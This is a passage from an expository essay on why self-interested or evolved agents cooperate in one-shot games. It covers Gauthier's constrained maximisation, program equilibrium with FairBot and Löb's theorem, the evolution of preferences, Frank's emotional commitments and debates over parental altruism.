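
Suppose the neighbour made himself trustworthy, and the woman saw this and helped him. Now he is due to paint the kitchen. He keeps the 3 he gained by being trustworthy whatever he does today, and painting will leave him 1 worse off. A disposition can be worth having even when acting on it is not, so it isn't obvious why a rational man would paint the kitchen.

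Gauthier replied that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. MacIntosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, reports the test for theories of rationality that underlies this reply. By this test, the correct theory is the one that would best advance a rational agent's aims if the agent obeyed it. Plain maximising fails because people who obey it lose the chance to make agreements.

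Threats are a problem for this reply. It might pay to be the kind of person who always carries out threats, because others would then give way. But if someone does not give way, and the threat was to burn down a barn the two of them share, then the view that acting on a profitable disposition is always rational implies that it is rational to burn the barn, which is hard to believe. Gauthier later tried to separate keeping agreements from carrying out threats. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he proposed that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it. The neighbour's plan to paint passes this test, since getting help with his move and then painting is worth 2 to him, while making no agreement is worth 0. Burning the barn fails it, since the man who made the threat ends up worse off than if he had never made it. The essays in Gauthier's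 *Rational Deliberation* (2022), almost all written after *Morals by Agreement*, move some distance from his original view.

MacIntosh proposes keeping the ordinary account of rational choice and changing what the agent wants. He argues that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, one must come to care more about keeping promises than about reducing one's own jail sentence. If the neighbour comes to dislike breaking his word to someone who has helped him, and this dislike counts for more than 1 in his payoffs, then painting is his best choice. He would have reasoned his way to a built-in motive, which would lead him to paint when the time came. This answers the objection about acting on a disposition, but only for people who can acquire a desire because it would be useful to have, and anyone else would need to have the desire already.

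### Choices that leak

A player who only maximises his own payoff can have a reason to cooperate in a one-shot game if the other player might notice a change of plan in time to react. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) models a player who intends to cooperate and believes that the other will cooperate with probability β. He also believes that if he switches to defecting, the other will notice with probability α and defect too.

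Cooperating is worth βb − c to him. After switching he pays nothing, but he receives b only if the other player was going to cooperate and noticed nothing, which is worth (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is better when

αβb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, αβ must exceed 1/3. If a player is certain that the other intends to cooperate, the chance that the other would notice him changing his mind must be greater than one in three. The threshold is c/b, the same as for relatedness, concern for the other and the chance of another round.

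In this model a player needs no special disposition to cooperate, because his choice affects what the other player does. The model gives the emigrating neighbour no reason to paint, since the woman already helped him a month ago. Capraro and Halpern meant it to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments where nothing can leak. They suggest that people form their beliefs about leaks in face-to-face dealings and carry them into the laboratory, where they are arguably out of place. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others see through them. If they are right, some apparent kindness to strangers comes from overestimating the chance of a leak.

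### Players who reason alike

In the 1960s, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport made a different argument for cooperating in a one-shot game, based on the players' similarity rather than on signals. He argued that if two fully rational players face the same problem, and each knows the other is rational, they will reach the same answer, just as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. Either both cooperate and get 2, or both defect and get 0, so both should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called such players "superrational" in 1985, in a passage that appears in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It.

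The argument can also apply to players who are not exact copies. Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as I do. My expected payoff is sb − c if I cooperate and (1 − s)b if I defect. Cooperating looks better when (2s − 1)b > c, which for the usual payoffs means s > 2/3.

Critics reply that this mistakes evidence of my twin's choice for a cause of it. My twin has finished reasoning by the time I choose, so my choice may tell me what my twin did, but it doesn't change it. Whatever my twin chose, I get 1 more by defecting. Decision theorists still disagree about whether a choice should be guided by what it indicates or only by what it causes.

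Similarity alone doesn't determine whether players cooperate. Two economists who have both learned the standard analysis think alike, and they both defect. Hofstadter therefore required each player to be rational, to rely on the others to be rational, and to rely on them to place the same reliance on everyone else. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it controversial that knowing of each other's similar abilities is enough for players to cooperate. They instead assume that each player can examine how the other decides, which is a stronger assumption but can be stated exactly.

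### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit computer programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's text, and then each makes a single move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

A program now known as CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one of them submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so both submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium. The dominance argument for defecting no longer applies, because a player who changes programs also changes what the opponent does.

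CliqueBot cooperates with very few other programs, and one extra space in the text is enough to make two CliqueBots defect on each other. Barasz and colleagues note that other theorists had described the same program before Tennenholtz. They also note that in the 1980s Binmore considered players who could read each other's descriptions, but still rejected cooperation as irrational. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responded to what its opponent would do, regardless of how the opponent was written. The obvious method is to run the opponent's code, but if both programs do this, each waits forever for the other to finish.

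Their solution, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal theory of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as the theory proves only true statements about the programs, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent will too.

Barasz and colleagues showed that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, a result they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. This outcome is not obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

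### Why two FairBots cooperate

The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, if there is a proof in arithmetic of "if S is provable, then S is true", then there is also a proof in arithmetic of S. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) applies the theorem to the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose S has a proof. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate. Arithmetic can establish this from the two programs' code, so it proves "if S is provable, then S".
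2. Logicians have a standard method for writing sentences that refer to themselves. It yields a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S".
3. Suppose L is provable. Arithmetic can then also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together with L, this gives a proof of S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give "if L is provable, then S".
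5. But this is exactly what L means, so the steps so far amount to a proof of L.
6. L is therefore provable, and by step 4, S follows. Arithmetic has proved that both FairBots cooperate. Each program finds such a proof and cooperates.

The argument needs only the conditional in step 1, which holds because of how FairBot works. It does not assume that S is true. The two programs can have different source code, and even be written in different programming languages, because the proof depends only on what they do.

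The argument depends on what the programs try to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect on each other when their search is long enough, because the same loop now runs through proofs of defection. This happens even though CupodBot seems more generous than FairBot. When CupodBot meets FairBot, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects.

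FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 when defecting would have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it meets FairBot's condition and can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

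### Limited searches and limited views

FairBot as first defined may search forever for a proof. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch limited it to proofs of up to k symbols and had it defect if it finds none. Two copies defect if k is too small for any proof to fit, and cooperate once k is large enough. Nobody has worked out how large k must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but their proof also shows only that a large enough k exists. They proved what the programs do because running the searches would be impractical.

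Simulation can take less computation than proof search if each program sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent. Suppose a program does this 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates outright, which takes about twenty steps on average. Every earlier step copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gains only 0.15 per meeting from such a program. Levine reports that advocates of simulation consider it more robust than proof search.

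Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in program games, a difficulty they share with repeated games. Duclaux and colleagues examined which equilibrium a population would reach. They took eight programs, including FairBot under another name, gave them the usual payoffs and let the more successful ones become more common. Some matches depend on an unsettled question about the length of proofs. Under one answer, every population started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation, and under the opposite answer, about 96% did. These figures hold for a small, hand-picked set of programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote the programs and developed ways to parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

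Duclaux and colleagues also reduced what each program could see, which brings the model closer to Gauthier's translucent people. A program received only the probability that it faced each possible opponent. It cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with was high enough. When programs required a total of 80%, every population reached full cooperation if the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but none did at 47%. When programs required only 50%, the threshold was 14% for signals based on behaviour and 7% for signals based on the text of the code. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

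They also proved a result that resembles Rosas's argument. If each player can always change what its program will do without changing anything the other can observe, every equilibrium without randomising has the same outcome as one in the ordinary game. In the donation game, that outcome is mutual defection. This supports Rosas's argument when deception is perfect. The simulations show that cooperation can survive a good deal of uncertainty when deception is imperfect, but they fix the quality of the signals, so programs can't try to improve their disguise as Rosas's egoists do.

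### Whether FairBot reasons its way to cooperation

FairBot reasons rigorously, but only about whether its opponent will cooperate. Its code already specifies that it will cooperate if it proves that the opponent will. A plain payoff maximiser that found the same proof would defect, because defecting against a cooperator yields 3 and cooperating yields only 2.

FairBot's code doesn't refer to payoffs. If b fell to 0.5 while c stayed at 1, two FairBots would still cooperate, and each would lose 0.5. A self-interested reasoner would stop cooperating, and so would an agent that cared about the other player as much as about itself, because its own loss would exceed the other player's gain. FairBot therefore acts from neither self-interest nor concern for others. It is closer to a person who has a fixed rule of returning help and is unusually good at finding out who will help.

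A player calculates when it chooses which program to submit. No program can earn more than 2 against FairBot, and another FairBot earns 2, so a player who cares only about its own payoff has good reason to submit FairBot. A player who expected to meet many unconditional cooperators would choose PrudentBot instead. In both cases the player has to give up the chance to reconsider. If it could switch programs after its opponent had committed to cooperating, it would switch to one that always defects and earn 1 more. The neighbour can still reconsider when the kitchen is due, and he has no code that the woman could have read a month earlier.

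Self-interested players can thus cooperate in a single encounter if their programs are fixed and fully visible, as Rosas's transparent egoists do. When only some partners can check, a player may be honest only with them. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and dishonest with anyone who looks gullible. His policy may be consistent, but an ordinary customer would still be wrong to trust him.

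## Reasoning players whose concern for others can evolve

MacIntosh's neighbour would have to reason his way into disliking broken promises, but he might instead have had the dislike since childhood, because people with it had done better over many generations than people without it. Economists study this possibility with models in which players' preferences evolve. Each player rationally chooses whatever best satisfies its own preferences, which may include guilt or concern for others, but the number of players who inherit or copy those preferences depends only on material payoffs. In the donation game, a player's material payoff is the benefits it has received minus the costs of its own donations, with nothing subtracted for guilt.

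Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the method in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explain Reciprocal Behavior in a Simple Strategic Game* (1992). It became known as the indirect evolutionary approach, because selection affects behaviour only through preferences. A preference that makes a person give up material payoff can still spread if others see it and treat that person better.

### How a wish to return favours can spread

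Suppose two strangers meet once. The first can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the second 3, and the second can then do the same in return. Everyone plays each role equally often. Some people are egoists. The others, the reciprocators, feel guilty if they don't return a favour, and this guilt outweighs the loss of 1 unit. In every other respect, including when they move first, they are egoists too.

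If everyone can see who feels guilt, a first mover knows that a reciprocator will return a favour and an egoist won't. The first mover gains 3 − 1 = 2 by helping a reciprocator and loses 1 by helping an egoist. Both types of first mover therefore help only reciprocators, and they earn the same in this role. As second movers, reciprocators receive 3 and guilt makes them give up 1 in return, so they earn 2, while egoists get no help and earn nothing. Even a single reciprocator earns more than the egoists around it, and selection continues until everyone is a reciprocator.

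### When partners cannot see it

Now suppose nobody can see who feels guilt, and first movers know only how common reciprocators are. Helping a random partner is worthwhile if more than a third of players will return the favour. While first movers help, egoists and reciprocators receive help equally often, but an egoist ends up with 3 and a reciprocator with 2. Reciprocators therefore become rarer until they make up only a third of the population, and first movers stop helping. Below that point guilt has no effect, because nobody has a favour to return.

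Between these extremes, a first mover might learn the partner's type with probability v and otherwise learn nothing. The table gives the average payoff of second movers.

| Chance v of seeing the type | Under a third reciprocators: reciprocator, egoist | Over a third: reciprocator, egoist | Where selection leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | Helping stops |
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0 | 2, 2.4 | A third are reciprocators |
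| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 2, 1.5 | All are reciprocators |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | All are reciprocators |

Reciprocators take over completely when v is greater than c/b (1/3 here). When v is lower, they survive as a minority because first movers who recognise them still help them.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the question much more generally in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) by allowing players to have any preferences over the outcomes of a two-person game. When players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the donation game means mutual cooperation. When they can't, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which means mutual defection. Dekel and colleagues also found that even a very small chance of seeing the other player's preferences can make an inefficient equilibrium unstable. A few conditional cooperators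 can do as well as defectors by defecting against everyone they don't recognise, and do better on the rare occasions when they recognise each other and cooperate.

This last result depends on the signal being reliable when it arrives. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, proved that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by switching) remains stable however often the signal arrives. Gauthier's recognition condition suggests why, since it requires cooperators who make up 1% of the population to recognise one another 51 times as often as they mistake an egoist for a cooperator.

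Herold (2010), in *Carrot or Stick*, found, however, that preferences for rewarding kindness and for punishing hostility can both survive unseen if people interact in separate groups, even randomly formed ones, and adapt their behaviour to the group they are in. In the favour game above, one more reciprocator might raise a group's share of reciprocators above a third, so that first movers start to help. That reciprocator then earns 2 as a second mover, where an egoist in the same position would have earned nothing. In a group that already has plenty of reciprocators, an egoist does better than a reciprocator. This fits Herold's finding that preferences for rewarding survive only alongside self-interested ones. Preferences for punishing either vanish or take over, plausibly because punishers lose a lot when many people are hostile and almost nothing once the threat of punishment has made everyone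 behave.

### Reciprocators who exploit one another

A person may also care more about people who are themselves caring. The economist David Levine proposed this in 1998 to explain bargaining and public goods experiments that neither self-interest nor simple altruism could account for. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan (2001) used a similar formula, in which player i's weight on player j's payoff is

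[αᵢ + λ(αⱼ − αᵢ)] / (1 + λ).

α measures how altruistic each player is, and λ measures how strongly the weight depends on the difference in altruism between players. Sethi and Somanathan showed that many reciprocal preferences of this kind can survive selection, but conjectured that fewer would if reciprocators had to compete with one another.

*Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) tested the conjecture by simulating populations of agents with different reciprocal preferences in various games. Reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best cooperative outcomes. Some populations raced towards the "moral high ground", and others went through unstable cycles of preferences. In some, hierarchies formed in which reciprocal agents exploited fellow cooperators.

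Under Sethi and Somanathan's formula, a cooperator could do this without being selfish. Suppose λ is 1.5, and one player has α = 0.95 and another has α = 0.85. In the usual donation game, a player helps if its weight on the other's payoff exceeds 1/3. Two players of the first kind give each other a weight of 0.38, and two of the second kind 0.34, so both kinds cooperate among themselves. But when the two kinds meet, the more altruistic player gives the other a weight of only 0.32 and receives 0.40. It defects and earns 3, while the other helps and loses 1. Giving less weight to a slightly less altruistic player therefore rewards higher values of α without making the two players cooperate. Like the first version of the favour game, the formula assumes that each player knows how altruistic the other is.

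### A trait that runs from selfish to selfless

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) simulated a simpler kind of concern. Each agent has a trait w between 0 and 1 and values an outcome at 1 − w times its own payoff plus w times the other player's. It always plays an equilibrium of the game in which both players' valuations replace the material payoffs. All 10,000 agents began with w = 0. They met in random pairs for one-shot games and reproduced according to their material payoffs, and one offspring in a thousand received a random new w.

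In Salahshour and Couzin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 5, a lone cooperator gets 0, and two defectors get 1 each. Two cooperators get R each, and they varied R between 1 and 5. If the other player defects, an agent prefers to cooperate when 5w > 1, which means its concern w must exceed 0.2. If the other player cooperates, defecting is worth 5 − 5w to the agent and cooperating is worth R, so it prefers to cooperate when w exceeds (5 − R)/5. When R is 4.5, this second threshold is 0.1, so an agent with w between 0.1 and 0.2 prefers to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, even though its concern is a fixed number and nobody programmed it to reciprocate.

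These conditional cooperators exist only when R is above 4, and cooperation evolved only in that range, but its level kept rising and falling. Conditional cooperators don't always cooperate with one another. At R = 4.5, for example, two with w = 0.15 each cooperate only half the time in the mixed equilibrium that the simulation uses. They earn less together than two unconditional cooperators would, so unconditional cooperators spread when defectors are rare. Defectors then spread by exploiting them, and conditional cooperators recover because they refuse to help defectors. Placing the agents on a grid, where they played only with their neighbours, made little difference.

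Salahshour and Couzin conclude that rational agents need not be selfish, but they acknowledge that their agents have perfect information about each other's altruism. The result also depends on cooperation being worth more when both players cooperate, as when two people carry a wardrobe that neither could lift alone. In the donation game, cooperating has the same cost and benefit whatever the other player does. With b = 3 and c = 1, both thresholds are 1/4, so no value of w makes an agent a conditional cooperator. An agent with any fixed weight in this game either helps everyone or helps no one.

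### An agent that infers what its partner values

The models so far give players information about one another. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that has to work out this information from behaviour. Theory of mind is the ability to explain what people do by what they want and believe. The agent does this by using Bayes' rule to update the probability that a partner is of a given type.

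With a single partner, the agent values an outcome at

own payoff + (probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator) × (partner's payoff).

The agent weights the other player's payoff by this probability, so it helps in the donation game when the probability exceeds c/b. The probability starts at 50%, so the agent helps a stranger when b = 3 and c = 1. The remaining 50% is split equally between a selfish type, which values only its own payoff, and an altruist, which values everyone's payoff equally.

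Suppose Alice refuses to help Bob in their first encounter, and actions go wrong 2.5% of the time. A selfish person would almost certainly refuse, while the other two types would do so only by accident. Bob's estimate that Alice is a reciprocator falls from 50% to less than 5%, so he refuses to help her. If Alice is a reciprocator who made a mistake, she can work out why he refused and doesn't hold it against him. When she helps him next time, his estimate returns to 50%, because whichever type she is, she has now made exactly one mistake. This is above 1/3, so he starts helping again, whereas two players using grim trigger would never have resumed cooperating.

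Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent, called the Bayesian Reciprocator, in populations of ten with selfish and altruistic players. The number of options, the costs and the benefits changed from one game to the next, so players could not apply a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat. More successful types were more likely to be copied. Selfish players were the most common type when pairs played fewer than three games together, but Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common when pairs played three or more. With nine games, Bayesian Reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players at error rates up to nearly 30%.

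Bayesian Reciprocators also spread when partners met only once, as long as others often saw their actions. They were more sensitive to errors of observation in this setting, because players who had seen different things still believed they shared the same evidence. Selfish players won once such errors reached 7.5%. In a separate test on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with populations of 100 and rivals that included tit-for-tat, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type in nearly all conditions.

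The agent reasons about what its partner is like. It chooses the best action for the current game and gives no value to future ones, so it doesn't calculate whether helping now will bring help later. It would help a partner it trusted even in a game that both knew to be their last. Its concern for others is built into its preferences, and its inferences about each partner determine how much of that concern the partner receives. The agent would be an unconditional altruist if the probability were fixed at 1. If its preferences didn't include the partner's payoff, it would never give up any of its own payoff to help, even if it could infer exactly what everyone wanted.

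The simulations therefore show that good inference makes a built-in concern more successful. They can't show that concern does better than explicit reasoning about reciprocity, because the selfish players don't plan ahead either. Even when selfish players met the same partner nine times, they defected in every game where helping would have lowered their own payoff.

### Emotions as commitments

Real people can't read each other's preferences directly, and strangers have no record to infer them from. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), Robert Frank argued that emotions can reveal these preferences. In one of his examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase. Pressing charges over its theft would cost him $300 in lost earnings, so a thief who knows him to be purely calculating can take it safely. If the owner is known to get angry enough to go to court anyway, the thief leaves the briefcase alone,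 and the owner never loses the $300. Similarly, someone known to feel guilty about cheating can be trusted to return a favour.

Both emotions bring these benefits only if other people can see them in advance. Frank pointed to signs such as blushing, tone of voice and facial expressions, some of which use muscles that few people can move at will. In an experiment he ran with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993), strangers talked for half an hour before playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and they predicted their partners' choices better than chance. The conversation also gave them other evidence, including any promises they made, so the result doesn't show that they relied on emotional signs.

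Frank's argument addresses a different problem from the impatience in the earlier account. Even a perfectly patient briefcase owner would let the thief go, because going to court would cost him $300 and the briefcase is worth only $200. His reasoning is sound, but it leaves him vulnerable because others can predict it.

### Cooperating without looking

A partner may also judge people by whether they calculate at all. *Cooperate without Looking* (Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak, 2015) models a repeated relationship in which the temptation to defect varies. In each round, the first player can find out how large the temptation is before choosing, or cooperate without checking. The second player sees whether the first checked and what he did, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

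Suppose cooperation is worth g to the first player in each round. With probability p he can gain only l by defecting, and otherwise he can gain a much larger amount, h. If his partner leaves as soon as he looks or defects, then cooperating without looking is worthwhile when

g/(1 − δ) ≥ pl + (1 − p)h.

The left side is the value of keeping the relationship, and the right side is the average temptation. If he looked, his partner would leave anyway, so he would take whatever temptation he found.

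Suppose the neighbours keep trading favours every month. The arrangement is worth 1 a month to him and δ is 0.9, so keeping it is worth 10. In 95% of months he could gain 2 by letting her down, and in the other 5% he could earn 50 from a day's work elsewhere. The average temptation is 4.4, which is less than 10, so he does well to help her without ever checking what else he could do that day. If he did check, he would take the 50 when it was available, since it is more than 10. Suppose also that she gains 1 in each month he helps and loses 30 when he fails her. A neighbour who checks is then worth 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55 a month to her, so she is right to end the arrangement.

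If the relationship were worth more than 50 to him, he could look and still be reliable. Not looking matters when large temptations are rare but too big to resist, and giving in to them hurts the partner badly. This condition refers only to the players' own payoffs, so a self-interested reasoner can satisfy it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that love and moral principle may have this function, by keeping people from considering what they would give up by cooperating.

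Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested part of this idea in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*. Participants could pay to help someone else. In one experiment they chose whether to find out the exact cost first, and in another the researchers measured how long they spent considering the decision. Other participants then decided how much money to trust them with. They entrusted more to people who had helped without calculating than to people who had calculated before helping, and the uncalculating helpers also proved more trustworthy.

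Participants were also more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they had decided, so at least part of this behaviour was for show, whether or not they realised it. Observers could still learn something true about the participants from it, though the sums were small and the experiments did not include a temptation like the day's work worth 50.

### Mimics

Parfit's objection to Gauthier applies to all these advantages, since an egoist who only appears reliable may do better still. In the monthly exchange, a neighbour who could look in secret would come in ordinary months and disappear when the offer of 50 arrived. He would gain about 24 this way, compared with 10 if he really didn't look. The woman would lose nearly 4 on average, so she would do better without him.

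Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake being a Bayesian Reciprocator, because the type shows only in behaviour, and imitating that behaviour means adopting it. They add that someone who only pretended to cooperate would be found out after defecting a few times. This argument covers egoists who defect early, but an egoist who knew which game was the last could help until then and defect once, as Row does in the model by Kreps and colleagues. The simulations included no such player, and the Bayesian Reciprocator considered only the types that were included. If these imitators became common, cooperation could unravel by backward induction.

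Whether egoists who fake outward signs of emotion do better than sincere reciprocators depends on how much faking reduces their payoff. Suppose that, among the strangers who exchange a single favour, reciprocators blush and egoists can learn to imitate this, which lowers their payoff by k per meeting. A mimic who receives help earns 3 − k, while a real reciprocator earns 2. If k is more than 1, mimics do worse than reciprocators. At k = 0.5 mimics do better, and they spread until only a third of the people who blush are sincere. First movers are then indifferent about helping someone who blushes. The population can settle there if first movers help blushers half the time, which gives mimics and reciprocators an average payoff of 1 each.

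A sign can therefore be reliable even if it can be faked, as long as people would lose more by faking it than by returning the favour. But what someone loses by faking a blush probably doesn't grow with the size of the favour, so a blush may be good evidence that he will return a borrowed ladder but poor evidence that he will repay a large loan.

Frank didn't expect honest people to drive out mimics completely, because examining a partner takes effort. Suppose a player in the donation game can give up 0.1 to find out for certain whether a partner is honest. If a share s of the population is honest, checking everyone and helping only honest partners yields 2s − 0.1, while helping everyone unchecked yields 3s − 1. Checking is better only while s is below 90%. Above that level, honest people stop checking, so cheats can exploit them and become more common. Once cheats exceed a tenth of the population,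 honest people start checking again and stop helping them.

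## Parental care: why selection did not leave it to calculation

A father who gets up at three in the morning to feed his baby can't expect the baby to return the favour. Selection can still favour the feeding under Hamilton's rule, because the child's relatedness to him is 1/2. That explains why the behaviour evolved, but the father need not care about his genes at all, so something else must motivate him to get up.

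A father who gets out of bed to tend his baby may simply want the baby to be well, in which case his desire for its welfare is ultimate. Or he may want to avoid the guilt he expects to feel if he stays in bed, in which case that desire is only instrumental. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that selection probably gave parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, calls parental care a wise choice of example, since selection almost certainly shaped it, whatever biologists decide about sacrifices for non-relatives.

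### Sober and Wilson's argument from reliability

Sober and Wilson compared an altruistic parent with a hedonistic one, whose only ultimate desires are to feel pleasure and avoid pain. They saw no reason to think that altruism was less likely than hedonism to arise by mutation, or that it used more energy, so they asked which parent would provide care more reliably.

Stich sets out the steps that an altruistic father and a hedonistic father would each go through. The altruist believes his baby needs help and works out that warming a bottle is the best way to give it. He already wants to do whatever helps most, so he warms the bottle. The hedonist wants to help only because he also believes he will feel bad if he doesn't. In another version, the baby's need already makes the hedonist feel bad, and he believes helping will stop the feeling.

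The hedonist's care can therefore fail in more ways. He might notice that the baby is hungry without feeling distressed, or his distress might be too weak to outweigh pleasures such as chocolate ice cream. Sober and Wilson added that a parent with both kinds of motive would do better than a pure hedonist. If each motive failed on 5% of nights, independently of the other, both would fail on only one night in 400.

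Stich finds these points unconvincing. Fear also works through a feeling, and it has to be much stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of a stubbed toe. Selection still produced fear rather than a bare desire to take protective action. An altruistic parent would need careful tuning too, as the philosopher Edouard Machery pointed out to Stich, because the desire to help the child has to outweigh the parent's other ultimate desires. Backups also have drawbacks, and people have only one heart and one liver.

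Stich takes another of Sober and Wilson's arguments more seriously. Suppose the hedonistic father feeds the baby every night and still feels miserable. He may conclude that feeding the baby doesn't make him feel better, and if that was his only reason for doing it, he will stop. Sober and Wilson wrote that his desire to help would survive only if he were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". Stich notes that the father needn't stop after one bad night, since he might decide that he had chosen the wrong remedy. But unlike the altruistic father, he depends on the belief that helping will make him feel better. Misleading evidence or a bad theory could also destroy that belief, and his care would then stop almost entirely.

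### Beliefs that experience cannot change

Stich replies that selection could have fixed the belief instead of the desire. Some mental states, which he calls "sub-doxastic", work like beliefs in reasoning but hardly respond to evidence. If the linguist Noam Chomsky is right, the grammatical rules people use when they speak are an example, because a speaker can have mistaken opinions about the rules and still follow them. Some psychologists also think children are born with assumptions about physical objects that keep influencing their judgements after they learn better theories.

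If the father's expectation of feeling bad were fixed in this way, no number of miserable nights would change it. His desire to help would still be instrumental, but it would be as dependable as an ultimate one. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled out the possibility that parents are egoists. He has since argued, in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, that even if people do have ultimate desires for others' welfare, evolution alone may not explain why.

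A hedonistic father is nearly as reliable as an altruistic one if he is permanently convinced that he will feel bad whenever he fails to help, because he will then expect earplugs not to end his distress. A permanent conviction that feeding the baby will end his own distress is not enough, since he can still discover that earplugs end it with less effort.

In either case, the father does not have to learn from experience that caring for his child is worthwhile. Stich's hedonist has selfish aims, but he can't revise the premise that leads him to help. A self-interested reasoner would drop a false premise as soon as the evidence went against it, so the hedonist is a poor example of one.

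### The cost of thinking

An egoist and an altruist who behave identically are equally reliable, so reliability can't explain why selection would favour one over the other. The philosopher Armin Schulz described this problem in a conference talk, *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither*. In his 2016 article of the same title, he argues that the psychologies behind helping differ in cognitive efficiency, and that organisms often face pressure to move away from purely egoistic motives.

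Stich's sketches suggest where such a difference could come from. Every time the baby cries, the hedonist has to connect the baby's need with his own future feelings before he wants to help, while the altruist can immediately choose a remedy. The hedonist could save effort by remembering that he should help without rechecking why. But he would then have a standing desire to help that didn't depend on what he expected to feel, and that desire is hard to distinguish from the altruist's.

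But efficiency alone doesn't favour concern for the child, since a bird that automatically put food into any open beak would need to think even less than a parent who cared. A desire for the child's welfare is more useful than a reflex when the child's needs vary, because a parent with that desire can work out whether to offer milk, a blanket or a doctor.

### When selection favours wants over calculation

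Economists have a more general theory of which decisions selection leaves to the individual. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager, an analogy they credit to Binmore. The manager knows things about the daily business that the owner doesn't, so the owner sets incentives and leaves many decisions to the manager. An inherited taste can reflect how a balanced diet benefited thousands of ancestors, but not where the fruit is this week. In their model, individuals do best if they inherit the value of each combination of foods and find out for themselves where to look.

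This doesn't yet explain why animals want food, sex or healthy young rather than simply as many descendants as possible. One reason is that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino imagine two ways of living. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual who tries each once and keeps whichever produced more, or tosses a coin after a tie, settles on A only two-thirds of the time. Even after three trials of each, it would settle on B 21% of the time. Individuals born preferring A average 5/3 offspring, while those who learn from one trial of each average 14/9, not counting the trials themselves. After ten generations, a family line with the inborn preference would be about twice as large as a line of learners that started at the same size.

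Inherited values also reduce the number of instructions an animal needs. To choose correctly between any two of 100 foods, it would need either 4,950 rules, one for each pair, or 100 values and the ability to compare them. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares these values to the scores that a chess program gives to pieces and positions. The program can't follow every line of play to checkmate, so it looks a few moves ahead and uses the scores to judge the position it reaches. Similarly, a parent can aim for a well-fed child without predicting how many grandchildren will result.

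A companion article, Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), shows that an individual with such values can adapt quickly to unknown odds by following a simple rule of thumb, without forming beliefs about probabilities. Vromen objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003) that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different once they are included.

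### How strong an inherited want should be

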